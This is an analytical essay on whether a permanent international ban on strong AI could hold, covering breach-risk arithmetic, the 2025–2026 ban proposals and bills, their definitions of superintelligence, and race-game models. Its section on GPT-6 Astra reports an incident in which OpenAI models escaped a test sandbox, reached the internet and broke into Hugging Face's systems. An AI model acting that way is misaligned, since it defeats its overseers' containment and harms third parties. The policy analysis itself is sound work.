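If there is one attempt a year to break the ban, stopping 99% of attempts leaves a 1% chance of a breach each year and a 37% chance that the ban lasts a century. Catching 99% of any kind of criminal would be exceptional for a police force, but for the ban to have a 90% chance of lasting a millennium, the authorities would have to stop about 99.99% of attempts, or 99.999% if there were ten a year.

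Better detection lowers the breach rate in two ways. It catches more attempts, and fewer builders will try if they expect to be caught. Deterrence works on companies and most officials, but it works less well on someone who thinks that strong AI will save the world, or on a government that expects no punishment.

s is unlikely to reach 100%. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, concludes that inspectors could not rule out hidden facilities with full confidence, even ones with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, though hiding a facility that large would be difficult. s could be high if strong AI needed that much hardware, but it would be lower if a much smaller facility were enough.

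The same level of enforcement may also become less effective over time. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the point where the leader stopped. After two years it would need less than six. Gan's inputs are illustrative too, but if computing power keeps growing, inspectors who were fast enough at the start could become too slow, even if they do their jobs as well as before. For a ban to last for ever, a(1 − s) has to fall towards zero fast enough that its sum over time is finite. If attempts double every twenty years, the share that gets past the authorities has to halve every twenty years just to keep the risk constant.

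### When nobody knows the risk

The calculations so far assume that p is known, but anyone assessing a real ban would be unsure of it. Putting a single best guess, such as 1%, into the formula would understate the ban's chance of lasting. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. The average is 1%, but the ban has a 53% chance of surviving a century, compared with 37% if the risk were known to be 1%. Over a millennium, the chances are 18% and 0.004%, and nearly all of the 18% comes from the possibility that the yearly risk is 0.1%.

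Sotos writes that spreading P out around an average makes survival less likely, which seems to contradict this. He is right when the spread comes from differences between actors. If a few builders are fanatics and the rest are harmless, the group is at least as dangerous as one in which every builder has the average chance of breaching the ban, and a single builder who is certain to act ends the ban at once. But uncertainty about a risk that applies to the whole ban makes survival more likely.

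A fuller version spreads belief over every possible rate. Suppose that it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1% a year, so that low rates are the most plausible but no rate is out of the question. Averaging the survival chance over all of them gives

1/(1 + 0.01t)

for survival to year t. That is 50% at a century and 9% at a millennium. The evolutionary theorist Sozou used this kind of average to explain why people discount delayed rewards as they do, and *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the derivation.

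Each year without a breach is also evidence that the ban is one of the safer ones. With this prior, the expected yearly risk after t years is 1/(100 + t), so it falls from 1% to 0.5% after a century. These figures match those for the ban whose risk really did decline, but here the risk is constant and people have only learned more about it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes the same confusion in research on how AI systems fail at long tasks, and notes that demographers have long known about it. When cases with different constant risks are mixed, the overall risk appears to fall because the riskiest cases drop out first.

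The longer such a ban has lasted, the longer people should expect it to continue. After t years, its median remaining life is 100 + t years, so a ban that had survived for a century would have an even chance of surviving two more centuries. This resembles Lindy's law, which *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) defines as the observation that the expected future life of a non-perishable thing, such as a technology, increases with its age.

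Years in which nobody could build strong AI are hardly evidence that people will abstain once they can, so the count of years without a breach should start when building becomes feasible, and arguably restart whenever building becomes much easier. Even this hopeful prior gives a ban no chance of lasting for ever, since 1/(1 + 0.01t) goes to zero as t grows. The chance is positive only if one gives some weight to worlds in which the total risk over all time is finite. Someone who is 10% sure that they live in such a world, and that the ban would certainly last there, can put the chance of "never" at about 10%.

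### Would the risk fall and stay low?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He thinks humanity can and should reach "existential security", which means keeping the total of these risks over the whole future within a strict budget. He considers zero risk impossible. The EA Forum post *What is existential security* quotes him at length. If the risk stayed at 1% a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If it instead fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, the risks would add up to only 10%, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%.

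The post's author adds that the yearly risk need not keep falling if it is low enough and the future is finite. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Ord gives two reasons why a continuing fall in risk may be easier to achieve than it sounds. Some work, such as building good institutions, lowers the risk in many later centuries at once. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so that people eventually stop facing new ones. The first reason applies fairly well to a ban on strong AI, because an inspectorate or a habit of obeying the treaty can outlast the people who established it. The second is not enough, because even if methods of building strong AI stopped improving, the breach risk could level off rather than fall, and a ban with a constant breach risk will almost certainly fail eventually.

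David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts that risk will fall in the way Ord needs. In *High risk, low reward*, he mainly argues against the view that existential risk is very high now and that reducing it is therefore astronomically valuable. If a high risk continues, he argues, the future will be short, so surviving one more century is worth less than people suppose. His opponents can avoid this conclusion if the present is a "time of perils", but that period has to be short and the risk after it very low.

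He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces that risk for a weekend and can expect a long life if she survives, while the other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die. A ban could be in either position. If the risk of a breach were 5% a year for ten years and tiny after that, the ban would have about a 60% chance of surviving those ten years. If the 5% risk lasted a century, the ban would have a 0.6% chance of surviving it.

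Thorstad then examines the reasons people give for expecting safety. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, and Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad thinks these hopes lack detail. He calculates that uniting the largest countries would give them at most twenty times as much reason to care about existential risk, because each already contains at least 5% of the world's people. That may underrate how much unity would help a ban. A united world would have fewer governments deciding separately whether to build strong AI, which would weaken the unilateralist's curse.

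Thorstad takes growing wealth most seriously as a reason to expect risk to fall. In a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, societies that get richer care less about extra consumption and more about survival, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people he is arguing with mostly fear new technology. He also objects that it assumes societies spend their money optimally, although each country would rather leave the cost of safety to others. Both objections apply to a ban on strong AI. A richer world could also pay for more inspectors, but more of its members could afford to build strong AI.

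Other reasons for optimism have little to do with breaches. The EA Forum's entry *Time of perils* reports Carl Shulman's view that catastrophes will quite likely become extremely rare within a few centuries if civilization survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. But defending against asteroids would not stop a secret laboratory from building strong AI. Settling other planets, which Thorstad also considers, could make a ban harder to keep because each settlement would be another place to inspect.

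Thorstad calls the arguments for a time of perils inconclusive, so the risk could still fall. He deliberately sets aside one of these arguments, that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. A permanent ban rules this out if the entity would have to be strong AI, as Goertzel's AI Nanny would.

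## What do the bans proposed so far commit anyone to?

The chance of a breach depends partly on what counts as one, and the bans proposed in 2025 and 2026 would prohibit different things. Two of the best-known proposals are public appeals, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. A third is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The other two are bills. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress two weeks later.

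None of these commits anyone to anything yet. People who sign the statement ask for a prohibition but don't promise to stop any of their own work. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Sobel's bill is due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, on 13 November 2026. Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026) reports that the government does not support it. It is also a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

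If the proposals took effect as their authors describe them, they would differ roughly like this:

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No limit stated | At least until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| *Keep the Future Human* | General AI well above human level | Worldwide | Until people choose to go further, with strong safety guarantees |
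| Draft treaty | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Member states, with pressure on the rest | Until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |
| US bill | Superintelligence, and for a time all work on advanced AI | United States | The ban is permanent, the pause temporary |
| UK bill | Superintelligence and some of the work that leads to it | United Kingdom | No end date |

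### What counts as superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A system as good as a competent professional at everything would not qualify, because somebody alive would still be better at each task. That system would be strong AI, so people could build it without violating the proposed prohibition on superintelligence.

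Aguirre proposes a lower but less precise limit. The closing chapter of Keep the Future Human, *The choice before us*, calls for hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability to "approximately human level". He argues that people already have AI that competes with them and don't need AI they can't compete with. Because the limit is only approximate, it would arguably allow a system that roughly matched people.

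The American sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill's own definition in much the same way as the release.

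Human-level AI counts as superintelligence under the first wording but not under the second. The first also requires only a broad range of tasks, which could be well under half of them, while the second requires most. The first summary therefore describes a ban on strong AI and some weaker systems, while the later wording allows AI that only equals people. In practice, though, software that reasons as well as a person will probably also read faster and remember more, so a system that matches people at most tasks may already exceed them at many.

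All the American versions have an alternative test, which covers any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the government. A system good enough at a few dangerous things could meet this test without being good at most things.

Sobel's bill uses only a test of this second kind. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI's published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Pinsent Masons quotes nearly the same words from the bill Sobel introduced. ControlAI's text does not mention human-level performance.

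This avoids the question of which humans and which tasks "human-level" refers to, but it also leaves out some strong AI. A system could do most office work as well as people do and pose no threat to the army. The same campaigners have also used another definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents an amendment, which Sobel argued for, that describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Read literally, this definition covers only systems that can do all three, so it may be narrower than the bill's.

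### Limits on computation, chips and research

Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which is an even higher bar than the Future of Life Institute's. But very little in their treaty depends on anyone recognising superintelligence. They think nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous abilities, so they want to stop early, before anyone creates human-level AI that could automate AI research. Their treaty therefore restricts what people need in order to build superintelligence.

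The treaty would limit the computation used to train AI systems, counted in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. It would ban training that takes more than 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for training that takes between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave anything smaller unrestricted. By the proposal's estimates, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Both models came out in 2025, so the treaty would forbid companies to repeat training they have already done.

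To check compliance, the member states would find existing AI chips and track new ones as factories make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips in monitored facilities until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

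The chip limit fits the upper threshold fairly well. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 16 of them running at half that rate would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations. But they would pass 10^22 in about two weeks. A small group could therefore break the rule on approval without owning enough chips to trigger an inspection, though breaking the outright prohibition would be much harder.

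The treaty also restricts research, because better methods could make AI more capable without more computation. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea". They would keep the restrictions narrow, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, but might extend them to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, so governments could interview many of them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

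The American bill also has a computation threshold, but only for its temporary pause. According to Stan, the pause would apply to AI systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is ten times the treaty's limit, and too high to cover DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

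The pause can end once the department has its staff and its rules, even if nobody has shown that advanced AI has become safe. A government could therefore shorten the pause by hiring quickly and writing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The permanent ban on superintelligence would continue however long the pause lasted.

ControlAI's draft also forbids some of the steps that lead to superintelligence. It lists "precursor skills", which include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, obtaining money and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve a system's skills in any of these areas would count as the offence of helping to develop superintelligence. Developers would also have to take precautions against improving these skills by accident, for example by filtering training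 data. Pursuing automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research largely on their own, would be an offence too.

That last offence is the closest any of the five texts comes to addressing AI systems as builders. The British draft can punish only people, companies and other bodies that the law can hold liable. An AI system is not one of these, so the draft punishes the people who would turn it into a builder. Casar makes a similar promise for the American bill, saying it would immediately halt the development of AI that can create new AI in place of humans.

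### Is GPT-6 Astra already over the line?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced his bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. He has an interest in saying so, and there is no agreed test for AGI. But if Astra does roughly match people at most cognitive tasks, then it is strong AI, and a decision never to build it would come too late. Supporters of a ban could then only try to prevent more systems like Astra, or more capable ones.

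The first American summary would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so Brockman's claim would come close to admitting to breaking the law. The new agency's duties would include supervising the destruction of superintelligence, and it might have to start with a product that people were already using. These consequences may be one reason the sponsors replaced "match or exceed" with "exceeds", although they may only have wanted a definition closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

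Under the later wording, the answer depends on which humans the court has in mind. Astra probably outperforms a randomly chosen adult on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning. It is much more doubtful that it outperforms an expert in each field, and the comparison is even harder to make if "domains" includes running a business for a year or looking after a classroom. Some executives now claim that their models have reached human level, but a company on trial under a ban would have every reason to emphasize what its model cannot do.

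The Future of Life Institute's definition almost certainly doesn't cover Astra. Even a system that deserved to be called AGI would not necessarily outperform all humans at most tasks. By Brockman's description, Astra would be close to Aguirre's limit but not clearly past it.

The British definition is harder to apply, because "circumvent" could be read broadly or narrowly. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during testing, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face is not an army or a police force, so the incident doesn't show that the models could defeat any of the authorities in the definition. A prosecutor might still argue that a system that can break into one well-defended network could break into a government's,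 and so circumvent the people who guard it. A court could reasonably reject that argument because it found the threat to national security too small.

But the incident is a clear example of the first precursor skill in ControlAI's draft, breaking into computer systems without human direction. A developer would commit an offence by setting out to improve that skill materially, or by improving it through recklessness. Having the skill would not by itself make a system illegal, so Astra might remain lawful in Britain while training a more capable successor there became a crime.

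The draft treaty would have a similar effect by simpler means. OpenAI must have used far more than 10^24 operations to train Astra, given that it used about 5 × 10^24 for a much less capable model a year earlier. Under the treaty, nobody could train such a system again, but the treaty aims to preserve the use of existing AI. However, Scher and colleagues write that if someone has already trained an AI that can substantially automate AI development, controls on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people use that AI. Their present framework concentrates on training. Sanders and Casar's release states that AI models can already "automate research to build smarter AI". If that is true to any large extent, the treaty would need more intrusive rules than the 2025 draft contains.

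### Could a later generation apply these definitions?

A limit of 10^24 operations would still be clear in 2090, but like any cap on computation, it would need lowering as methods improved. Scher and colleagues allow the treaty's members to change the thresholds.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The draft requires only a small number of parties to consent to a change, so that the council can respond quickly. This would also make the treaty easy to weaken. If both countries came to want larger AI systems, they could raise the limit without persuading many others.

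Comparisons with humans raise a different problem, because human abilities may change. If people came to rely on permitted AI for writing, arithmetic and planning, and got worse at doing these things alone, more systems would exceed human performance without having improved. Or drugs or implants might make people better at most tasks, and a system that was illegal in 2030 could become legal in 2090. A law could avoid this by comparing systems with people's abilities at a fixed date, but none of the definitions does.

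The British definition has the same weakness in another form. Whether a system could defeat the police depends on how good the police are, so better defences would shrink the class of forbidden machines. That may be sensible, since a ban on dangerous systems has little reason to cover ones that nobody needs to fear. But it would be very hard to test whether a system meets the definition. An inspector can't safely let a system try to overcome the armed forces, so later governments would have to infer whether it could from its performance on smaller tasks. The American test of being able to disempower humanity has the same problem.

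ControlAI's draft deals with some of this by leaving the details to ministers. They could add new precursor skills and new categories of forbidden research, and would have to review the prescribed precautions at least every six months. Ministers could therefore keep the law up to date with the technology for as long as they wanted to. But a minister who thought the ban foolish could approve weak precautions while the prohibition remained law.

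### Whom would they bind, and what about everyone else?

Under the American bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains means being forced to dissolve. The British draft allows life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A court would also have to confiscate the forbidden system, including its code and every copy, and normally order its destruction. The draft also applies to the government, so the army could not secretly build what companies were forbidden to build.

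But ControlAI's draft would reach only developers who carried out or directed work in Britain, not those who did everything in another country.

Scher and colleagues' estimates from 2025 suggest that a ban in one country would postpone the problem only briefly. If the United States stopped, they think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped without making others do the same, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They admit that nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's systems to superintelligence.

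The sponsors of both bills accept that they need other countries' cooperation. The American bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Sobel's bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide prohibition. ControlAI's draft calls for at least one meeting of ministers from different countries every six months and a yearly report to Parliament on the negotiations. It also recommends that an agreement let members take measures to induce other states to join. According to Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers have asked the prime minister to pursue such an agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

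A national law can require a government to seek an agreement, but not to obtain one. The government could hold every required meeting, write every required report and still fail to reach an agreement every year without breaking the law.

Only the draft treaty contains a plan for countries that refuse. Its members would deny them AI chips and chipmaking machinery, and press them through diplomacy and sanctions. If someone still worked towards superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The phrase is vague, presumably on purpose, and could include sabotage or military attack. Members would therefore have to abstain themselves and also be ready to act against a builder who had never agreed to the rules. The argument from later builders requires this readiness if some of those builders will not abstain by choice.

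The two public appeals contain much less about this. The Future of Life Institute's statement is a single sentence that does not mention countries. Aguirre thinks his limits would require international cooperation, but "less than one might think".

### Which of them mean "never"?

Only the two bills contain a prohibition with no stated end. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, uses "permanently" for the ban on superintelligence and "temporarily" for the pause on advanced AI. ControlAI's draft has no expiry date and no conditions for lifting the prohibition. Both would be ordinary laws, though, so a later legislature could repeal them.

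The reasons people give for the American bill are often less permanent than the ban. Sanders wants to forbid systems "that humanity cannot fully control", a reason that would not apply to a system humanity could fully control. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". A person can consistently support a permanent law because it is the best one on offer and expect to want it changed later. But a future Congress that asked what the supporters had intended would find at least two answers.

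The British draft is written as a permanent ban, but its definition may allow an exception. A superintelligent system is illegal because it "can cause serious damage" to national security. If engineers learned to build a very intelligent system that was physically unable to get around human authorities, it would not meet the definition. Building it would not be the main offence, although the work might still break the rules on precursors. A system that could overpower the authorities but reliably did not would still be illegal, because it "can" do the damage. Under the draft, neither good intentions nor compliance with voluntary safety codes is a defence. The American definition has no such exception, since it covers anything that exceeds people at most tasks, however safe.

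The other three texts are conditional, but they differ in how easy it would be to tell whether their conditions had been met. Aguirre wants strong safety guarantees and "a meaningful global dialogue" first, but he does not say who would judge the guarantees or how the dialogue would reach a decision.

Scher and colleagues are more detailed, though they leave the exact terms open. They suggest keeping the treaty in place until a research field has a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend, and there is an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting the conditions could take decades. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders may end the treaty before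 then if they fear that a secret project will build superintelligence anyway and would rather build it themselves.

Strictly read, the Future of Life Institute's statement sets only minimum conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence. The prohibition is "not lifted before" scientists and the public are satisfied, but signatories have not agreed that it should be lifted then. People who disagree about the final aim can therefore sign the statement. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a comment that Hardin reproduces, discusses how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense and simply requires adequate safety measures.

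The public may be closer to Russell than to Fry. In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Many of these people would presumably drop their objection if scientists did agree. The statement's second condition, public support, could then be met soon after the first, and the coalition would have to decide whether it had wanted to delay superintelligence or to prevent it permanently.

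## Would those who can build it now agree to stop?

The states and companies closest to building strong AI would have to accept a ban before any later generation could keep one. Many people expect them to refuse. The cadets and staff whom Chalmers consulted at West Point expected the United States not to hold back. They thought AI more intelligent than people would be risky for the country if Americans built it, but far riskier if, say, the Chinese built it first. Shulman, building on Chalmers, wrote that an arms race may give states reason to pursue even very dangerous research in the hope of taking the lead.

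One conversation from before 2010 is poor evidence of what a government would do. But the cadets' reasoning is still the usual objection to a ban, and it holds only if the danger depends mainly on who builds the machine.

### Two games

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to stop or race, without knowing what the other will do. Each number is a rating of how good an outcome would be for A, and B's ratings are the same with the roles reversed.

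| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 5 | 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B stops, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by confessing, whatever the other does. Exchanging promises wouldn't help A and B, since each would gain by breaking its promise. They would need some way to penalize cheating.

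This table leaves out the possibility that strong AI kills or disempowers its own maker. Suppose there is a 20% chance of that if anyone races, whether one state does or both, and that it would be worth −10 to each of them. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 to A. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives:

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3 | −2 |
| A races | 2 | −1.2 |

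If B stops, A now prefers to stop too. If B races, A still prefers to race, because it is in danger either way and racing at least gives it a chance of winning. This game is called a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Once both states have stopped, neither wants to start again, but if both are racing, neither wants to be the only one to stop.

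With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes about 13%. As the chance rises further, each state needs less confidence that the other will stop. At 15%, A should stop only if it is at least 77% confident in B stopping too. At 20% it needs to be 44% confident, and at 50% only 8%. If disaster were certain, A would gain nothing by racing, whatever B did.

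### Would frightened leaders comply?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think building strong AI with anything like present methods would almost certainly end in disaster. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any government that understood this would fear for its survival and want to join a treaty and help enforce it. They think people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to gamble on those odds.

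With the payoffs above, racing alone would be worth 4.25 and stopping together only 3, so racing alone wouldn't be reckless. A leader who rated extinction at −35 instead of −10 would be indifferent between the two. So the disagreement is partly about how likely disaster is and partly about how much worse it would be than losing to a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. This supports their claim that governments rarely seek their own destruction, but it is less reassuring about whether governments would obey a ban on building something. North Korea built the weapons and could own them without being destroyed. Its leaders would have to believe that they could not safely own strong AI, and keep believing this each time a new system seemed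 to work well.

They would want the great powers to warn any leader who remained unconvinced that those powers would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, and would use military force if necessary. This would make racing less attractive even to a government that thought the danger imaginary, but it requires most of the powerful states to be convinced already.

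### How dangerous is the race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens if nobody stops. *n* teams compete to build the first AI, and each decides how much safety to give up for speed. A team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and μ. Its safety level, *s*, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

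They then look for safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. The chance grows with the number of teams because a team's recklessness only hurts it if it wins. With more rivals, it is less likely to win, but cutting a corner still improves its chances by as much as before.

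Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If *e* = 1 and μ = 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all precautions, the chance of disaster is:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
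| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable each team is makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. When two teams know nothing about either team's capability, both take every precaution.

Extra teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then cut corners and the best of many teams is seldom weak. With enmity *e* at 0.5 and the importance of skill μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Among five teams that know nothing about capability, halving *e* from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk in the table from 60% to 20%.

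In the model, teams can choose to be careful but cannot agree to stop, so it can't be used to judge whether a ban is possible. It does suggest that a failed ban could leave the world worse off in one respect, because states that had inspected each other for years would know how close their rivals were if the race began again.

### When is it rational to stop?

A more recent model does let the players stop. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.

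In the game, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or pause. A pausing state takes maximum precautions, so if it wins it keeps control of its AI. A racing state is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* = 1. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be greater than 1. The game also includes σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and whether anyone can.

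If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

where *P* is its chance of winning if both make the same choice, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

For two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, a pause by both is stable if *C* is at least about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that, both race. If *C* is above about 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival races. Between the two values the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily put *C* above 1.6, but a government that mostly pictures an expensive accident might not.

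In the model, a large lead makes the leading state more willing to pause and the other state less willing. Suppose the frontrunner would have an 88% chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race because that is its only good chance of catching up. The laggard joins the pause only when *C* reaches 3.6. If the model is right about this, an American effort to stay far ahead of China could make a joint pause harder to agree on.

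Uncertainty makes it easier to agree to stop. If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds for equal states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that it would win a race. But that uncertainty will probably shrink as AI improves, so governments that wait until superintelligence looks close may find it harder to stop, even if they fear it more.

The model also makes stopping look easier than it would be under a permanent ban. When both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, safely, so each keeps a chance at the prize. Under a permanent ban neither would, and a state that cheated would have no competitor to beat. If the rest of the model stays the same, such a ban is stable only when

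*C* ≥ (0.85 − *v*)/0.15,

where *v* is the value to each state of a world without superintelligence. If *v* is 0.5, which is what equal states can expect from a joint pause when *W* = 1, then *C* must be at least 2.3. If *v* is 0, it must be at least 5.7. A state that was content with the world as it is, with *v* at 0.85 or more, would need no fear of catastrophe at all.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. Real states choose repeatedly, and a state that loses the race might go on to build its own superintelligence anyway. Governments also have domestic rivals, so an American president may care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. They expect that adding more states would narrow the conditions under which a pause could happen. They also treat self-interest as necessary but not sufficient for a moratorium, because states may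 still be unable to check on each other.

Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control is weaker than the mathematics. It includes open letters, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed that year, and the founding of AI safety institutes. But a state can fund a safety institute while racing to build strong AI, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

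### What the companies say

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). By August, 1,376 people had signed, at least a quarter of them anonymously (Deseret News, 2026). The signatories asked only for the means to slow down later, although the Deseret News column describes their request as a call to slow down until humans can control AI.

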